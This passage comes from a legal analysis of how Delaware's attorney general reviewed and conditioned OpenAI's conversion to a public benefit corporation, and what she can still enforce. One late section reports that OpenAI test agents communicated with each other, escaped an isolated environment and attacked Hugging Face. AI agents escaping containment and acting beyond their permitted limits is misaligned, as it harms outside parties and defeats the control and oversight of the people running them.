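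Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, proposed a different measure of value. On September 11, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would receive a stake worth $100 billion in the new public benefit corporation, about a fifth of the company's estimated $500 billion value. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, sent the next day, attributed much of OpenAI's recent rise in value to the planned removal of the caps on investors' profits. The group wanted the nonprofit to receive at least the difference between $500 billion and what the company would have been worth with the caps.

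That measure would probably fail in Delaware because it would give the charity the entire gain from the restructuring, including any part that came from new investors' money. The claim to part of Alleghany's tax saving failed on similar grounds in *Oberly*. A court would be more likely to ask what the nonprofit's right to profits above the caps was worth to the nonprofit. Any estimate would be very uncertain, because the right would pay out only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable.

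### Maryland's refusal of CareFirst

CareFirst's sale to WellPoint needed approval from regulators in three jurisdictions, including Maryland. Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, rejected it on March 5, 2003, finding that the price of more than $1 billion undervalued the company. Insurance Journal (2004) reported that he also found the deal was full of conflicts of interest and would have enriched executives by up to $119 million. WellPoint withdrew, and Maryland passed a law that sought to secure CareFirst's nonprofit mission and included a five-year moratorium on conversion.

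Larsen's reasons closely match the parts of Delaware's entire fairness test. The low price would count against the directors on fair price, and the payments to the executives would raise doubts about whether they had bargained for the charity or for themselves.

The refusal also affected Delaware. Maryland's reforms gave its officials a say in nominating CareFirst's board, which also oversaw the Delaware plan. In 2004 Delaware's insurance commissioner, Donna Lee Williams, ordered the plan to leave CareFirst. She complained that some of the new nominees were "unfamiliar" with it and worried that the reforms would inhibit the company's growth. Her successor upheld the order in 2006, which left the Delaware insurer independent again until the Highmark deal. Maryland's attempt to protect its charity had changed who governed Delaware's, and the two attorneys general overseeing OpenAI faced the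 same kind of risk.

### The Howard Hughes Medical Institute

The Hughes litigation resembles the OpenAI case in what the charity owned, although the dispute was not about a conversion. When Howard Hughes founded his medical research institute in 1953, he gave it the stock of Hughes Aircraft, a large defense contractor. The attorney general later sued over who should run the institute, and the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled on standing in 1979. Because the institute owned Hughes Aircraft, the suit would also settle who controlled the company.

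In 1984 the court appointed a new board of trustees. The following year the trustees sold Hughes Aircraft to General Motors for about $5 billion, which made the institute one of the richest charities in the country. The trustees made that decision themselves. The attorney general's suit had led to a properly constituted board but had not sought a sale.

This is the strongest Delaware example of what an attorney general can achieve at a charity that owns a major business, and it rested on the same common-law power that Jennings had. The coalition did not mention it in its petition, nor did Public Citizen in its September letter. Both groups asked for OpenAI's charitable assets to be transferred to other organizations, a more drastic remedy than new directors.

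The sale itself is a poor guide for OpenAI. Hughes Aircraft made radar and missiles, so it was valuable to a medical research charity only as a source of money, but OpenAI's business develops the technology that its nonprofit's purpose concerns.

### Fair value and control

In the health conversions, the charity gave up its business to private owners in exchange for payment, and a foundation with new directors spent the proceeds on health. This worked reasonably well because money can buy much of what a nonprofit insurer provides, such as care for people without insurance. Regulators mostly had to establish the price and keep the foundations independent.

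OpenAI's December 2024 plan fitted that pattern, but under the May 2025 plan the nonprofit would keep control of the business as well as a minority stake in it. Jennings therefore had to consider whether the stake was a fair exchange for the nonprofit's old economic rights and whether the nonprofit would really control the business. The health cases help answer the first question but are of little use for the second.

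OpenAI's critics disagreed about whether it mattered more for the nonprofit to be paid for its control of OpenAI or to keep it. The coalition wanted the price to include the value of the nonprofit's right to direct OpenAI, and the proceeds to go to independent charities. *Not for Private Gain* called for the nonprofit to keep that right. The two remedies are hard to combine because the nonprofit would give up control by selling it.

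Public Citizen wanted the nonprofit dissolved and its stake and control transferred to new charities. As a partial compromise, it asked that at least the new shares go to independent charities, because it regarded the existing nonprofit as a "rubber stamp" for the business and expected its grants to serve the company's interests. The compromise would have kept the company separate from the people who spend the money, as in the health model. But it would also have left control with the existing board, which Public Citizen distrusted, and that board would not have had the votes attached to the new shares.

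Delaware's health law requires the new foundation's directors to be independent of the for-profit company. This makes sense if their job is to give away money, but it is awkward for a charity like OpenAI's, whose directors supervise an AI developer and so need to know the company well and have authority over it. Although they should not profit from its decisions, they cannot be as independent of it as the health law requires.

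A 2026 amendment to Delaware Code's *Not-for-profit Healthcare Conversions* bars for-profit buyers from taking control of nonprofit acute care hospitals until July 2028. It presumes a change of control if an outsider gains the right to appoint even one director or to veto major decisions. LegiScan's *DE SB313* (2026), a draft of the bill, explains that private equity firms could gain influence over a hospital "incrementally", without completing a conversion. The coalition had made a similar complaint about OpenAI, tracing a series of steps since 2019 that weakened the nonprofit's control of the business. The amendment protects only hospitals, so for any other charity the attorney general still has to show a court that the charity is losing control.

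## How did Jennings use these powers on OpenAI, and what can she still enforce?

Jennings never sued OpenAI over the restructuring. She relied on her power to sue, and waited until OpenAI had changed its plan and accepted conditions before agreeing not to object.

### The review

On October 9, 2024, Jennings wrote to OpenAI asking to review any deal before it closed. She could not require a review, but OpenAI had good reason to agree because she could still sue after closing.

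That December she filed a brief in Elon Musk's federal lawsuit against OpenAI in California as an amicus, someone who is not a party to the case. She told the court that Delaware was watching and investigating OpenAI's transition, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). The brief put her review on record without committing her to Musk's side, and she could still bring her own case later because a judgment binds the parties and not an amicus.

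Musk and his fellow plaintiffs welcomed Jennings's investigation but said it came too late and could not protect their interests (Mealey's, *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late*, 2025). They were right about their interests, but her job was to represent the public rather than Musk, a donor who had become a competitor of OpenAI.

Her office also hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company, which the Delaware Department of Justice describes as an independent financial adviser. In *Oberly*, the attorney general lost his challenge to the price partly because his own evidence showed the deal was fair. To avoid the same result, Jennings needed her own estimate of what the nonprofit was giving up, especially its right to profits above the investors' caps. Her announcement of the outcome included no figure from Moelis.

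OpenAI made its largest concession in May 2025, months before the review ended, when it dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI told Bonta's office in California that its board had decided this after consulting civic leaders and both attorneys general. Jennings's office credited "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Musk's lawsuit and the critics' campaign also put pressure on OpenAI to drop the plan, so it is hard to say how much Jennings influenced the decision.

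### The conditions

Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection on October 28, 2025, and Delaware posted the text on its news site. The day before, OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Department of Justice (2025) that contains nearly the same terms and also commits the company to keeping its headquarters in California. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions in all.

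The nonprofit controls the new PBC through special Class N shares. It alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission, sell material assets or weaken the Class N rights. These protections last only while the nonprofit holds the shares, and its board may choose to give them up.

Under the PBC's certificate, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit began with 26 percent of the common shares. If votes are proportional to shares, its opponents would have needed about nine-tenths of the remaining shares to remove a director over its objection. That fraction falls as the PBC issues new shares and the nonprofit's percentage shrinks.

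The conditions about purpose exempt safety and security issues from the balancing rule for PBCs. On those issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board but may attend all the PBC's board meetings.

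The usual balancing rule still applies outside safety and security. Not for Private Gain called it regrettable that the exception did not explicitly cover other areas where profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying. The committee's authority also depends partly on a board resolution of September 15, 2024, that OpenAI has not published.

Shareholders might challenge the safety rule. OpenAI put it in the PBC's certificate, relying on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a certificate alter how a board runs a company. But a certificate cannot contradict Delaware law. An investor who lost money because the committee blocked a release could argue that the safety rule conflicts with the balancing rule in section 365 and is therefore invalid. OpenAI could reply that section 141(a) permits the safety rule and that investors knew the terms when they bought. OpenAI's argument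 seems better, since the safety rule covers only one class of decisions, but it is untested.

No condition fixed the size of the nonprofit's stake, although Jennings listed fair financial treatment of the nonprofit among her three main concerns. The 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion, up from the $100 billion OpenAI had announced in September. The nonprofit also received a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In exchange, it gave up its claim to profits above the caps.

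OpenAI did not disclose how many shares the warrant covers or the details of the old caps, so outsiders cannot judge whether the exchange was fair. Bonta's agreement not to object relied on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Not for Private Gain also raised the concern that the warrant would reward the nonprofit for favoring speed, even though the nonprofit's committee is supposed to be able to slow OpenAI down.

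The nonprofit's access to technology is better defined. The PBC must provide research, models and staff support free of charge when the nonprofit reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides.

The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or a reduction in the Class N rights. This adds to her powers by giving her time to seek an injunction before a deal closes, though far less than the 180 days under the health conversion law.

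A committee of the nonprofit's board must also be available to meet with her office twice a year, and senior PBC executives must be available every quarter. She may hire experts to review the transactions that require notice. Under California's version, the nonprofit pays for these experts, rather than the business.

### A promise, a contract or a settlement?

California's memorandum reads like a contract. Both sides signed it and agreed to take disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither can end it without the other's written consent. Bonta promised he "shall not object" if the stated conditions held.

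The legal status of Delaware's Statement is less obvious. At a minimum, the Statement is a conditional promise not to sue. It may also be a contract, since such a promise can support one, and Not for Private Gain treats both states' documents as agreements that bind OpenAI. It is not a settlement in the usual sense, because Jennings had filed no lawsuit and no judge approved the terms. OpenAI therefore could not be in contempt of court merely for breaking a term.

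The difference would matter if OpenAI broke a condition. If the Statement were a contract, Jennings could ask a court to order OpenAI to comply. If it were only a conditional promise, the breach would free her to raise her original objections, but by then investors would have relied on the new structure, and a judge might be reluctant to undo it.

Jennings does not need to settle this question for the main conditions on control and safety, because they are also in the PBC's certificate or its contracts with the nonprofit, which the nonprofit can enforce. The meetings with her office may be harder to enforce, because they depend on the Statement itself.

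The Statement probably also limits what Jennings can challenge, because under *Oberly* a decision not to sue can ratify a deal. She made her non-objection conditional and kept the right to go to court, but she would struggle to attack the price on facts that she and Moelis already had. She would have a stronger case if new evidence showed that OpenAI had withheld something important. Bonta's promise expressly depends on OpenAI having disclosed all material facts.

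### How far her authority reaches into the PBC

Before the final terms were settled, Not for Private Gain argued that the attorneys general would lose much of their authority when the business became a PBC. Under the old structure, the nonprofit managed the for-profit company through an entity it wholly owned. The attorneys general could supervise the nonprofit's directors, who ran the business.

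A controlling shareholder has less power because it can elect directors and sometimes remove them, but does not manage the company. The coalition argued that even replacing the directors might not help, because the new ones would have the same duty to balance mission and profit and might reach the same decision. Charity law gives an attorney general no direct authority over a PBC board that makes this choice. Only shareholders could then enforce the balancing requirement, and the coalition knew of no reported case in which any had done so.

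The coalition proposed putting a primary duty to the mission in the PBC's certificate. It also proposed giving the nonprofit powers at least as strong as its old ones, or creating another independent means of enforcement. The final terms included the primary duty only for safety and security. The nonprofit gained an approval right in that area and kept its power over appointments, but it no longer managed the business. In November 2025 the coalition called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission.

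Its objection therefore holds for most commercial decisions. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the deal, describes a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and the chipmaker Cerebras. According to the report card, Altman, Greg Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, personally held shares in Cerebras. If the nonprofit had signed the contract, Jennings could have challenged it directly and might have made the directors prove it was fair. Because the contract belongs to the business, she would have to show that the nonprofit's directors breached their own duties by failing to respond.

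That would be awkward to prove because the two boards share most of their members. When the restructuring closed, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. If the nonprofit board had wanted to remove the PBC's directors for neglecting the mission, it would have been voting mostly on its own members. The conditions require annual training for these directors, which may help them recognize the conflict but doesn't remove it.

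The objection is much weaker on safety. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its members owe their duties to the mission. If they allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, Jennings could sue them under the common law that applies to any Delaware charity.

### Can anyone else enforce the mission?

Musk's lawsuit was the main attempt to enforce OpenAI's mission without an attorney general. On March 4, 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block the restructuring before trial (*Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025).

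Musk had given OpenAI more than $44 million without a contract or other document setting terms, so he relied on emails to argue that he had created a charitable trust. In September 2017 he threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to remaining a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about that structure. The defendants produced evidence that Musk himself had considered making OpenAI a for-profit. Gonzalez Rogers called his chance of success "a toss-up". She wrote that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion causes irreparable harm, and offered an early trial.

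OpenAI and the other defendants also disputed Musk's standing to sue, in effect arguing that he was trying to do the attorneys general's job. For purposes of the motion, the judge accepted Musk as a settlor, the person who creates a trust, and cited a modern trend toward letting settlors sue. Delaware's *Wier* decision ruled against donor standing, so Musk would probably have had more difficulty in the Court of Chancery.

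Musk's claim that OpenAI's directors had engaged in self-dealing failed even in California. State law lets only the attorney general, the charity, its current members, directors and officers, and anyone the attorney general authorizes bring such suits. He had asked Bonta for authorization and received no answer. In April 2025 Bonta's office declined to join the suit, saying it did not see how the case served the public interest, according to *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

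The agreements of October 2025 did not end Musk's case. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). California's memorandum supports him only in that it expressly leaves other litigation unaffected. In April 2026, OpenAI asked both attorneys general to investigate Musk for what it called "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

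The case went to trial that spring. No ruling on Musk's gifts could take away Jennings's power to act for the public, because she had taken part only as an amicus.

PBC shareholders are the other possible enforcers, but most of them invested to make money. The nonprofit is an exception, and it owns far more than the 2 percent needed to enforce the balancing requirement, so it could sue the PBC's directors. If the nonprofit's board refused for disloyal reasons, Jennings could sue that board.

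### The first year under the conditions

Testimony at Musk's trial gave the first public evidence of how the safety committee was using its powers. Kolter said in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He reported no pushback. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His description fits poorly with conditions that gave a committee of the nonprofit the final say on safety.

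In September, Not for Private Gain (2026) assessed 20 commitments across the two states' documents. It rated five as met, eight as presumably met, three as potentially breached, and the other four as undecided or only partly met. One of the three potentially breached commitments was to give the nonprofit enough resources. The coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although it had hired people to make grants.

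On September 9, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to only the nonprofit's board. The conditions gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who serves only on that board. OpenAI did so about six weeks before the deadline, and the report card criticized it for doing the bare minimum. The nonprofit's board now has 11 directors, and all but Christiano and Kolter serve on both boards.

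As Jennings's office summarized it, Delaware's condition requires two nonprofit directors to stay off the PBC's board, and the appointment clearly satisfies that. California's memorandum calls for one "current" nonprofit director besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" meant someone already on that board in October 2025, an existing director should have left the PBC's board instead. The critics accepted that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, and Bonta could reasonably do the same.

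A more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another, and around 700 took part in the attack. According to Not for Private Gain, on June 27 OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

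Jennings's office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI after the break-in, Baker (2026) reported on November 2 in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. Alabama's attorney general had also issued a subpoena in August to find out whether OpenAI had violated consumer protection law (MLex, 2026). Bonta had served one as well, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

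Delaware's attorney general can pursue a case like this under consumer law or charity law. Under consumer law, she would treat OpenAI much as Alabama does, as a company that may have harmed or misled its customers. Charity law would let her examine whether the nonprofit's directors did their job, which Alabama has no comparable authority to do with a Delaware charity.

The conditions forbid the PBC's directors to weigh profit in safety decisions. The break-in alone would not prove a breach, because directors can make a bad decision for honest reasons. Jennings would need evidence that commercial pressure affected the choice to continue testing. For a case against the safety committee, she would need to know what its members had learned about the earlier incidents and what they did in response. She could look for this evidence in board minutes, internal messages and the committee's unpublished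 resolution.

The powers under the Statement belong to the office, so they pass in January 2027 to the winner of Delaware's 2026 election for attorney general. That person may soon have to deal with a stock market listing, which OpenAI's finance chief has told employees to expect in 2027 or sooner. If the listing would weaken the nonprofit's Class N rights, the attorney general will have 21 days' notice to decide whether to go to court.
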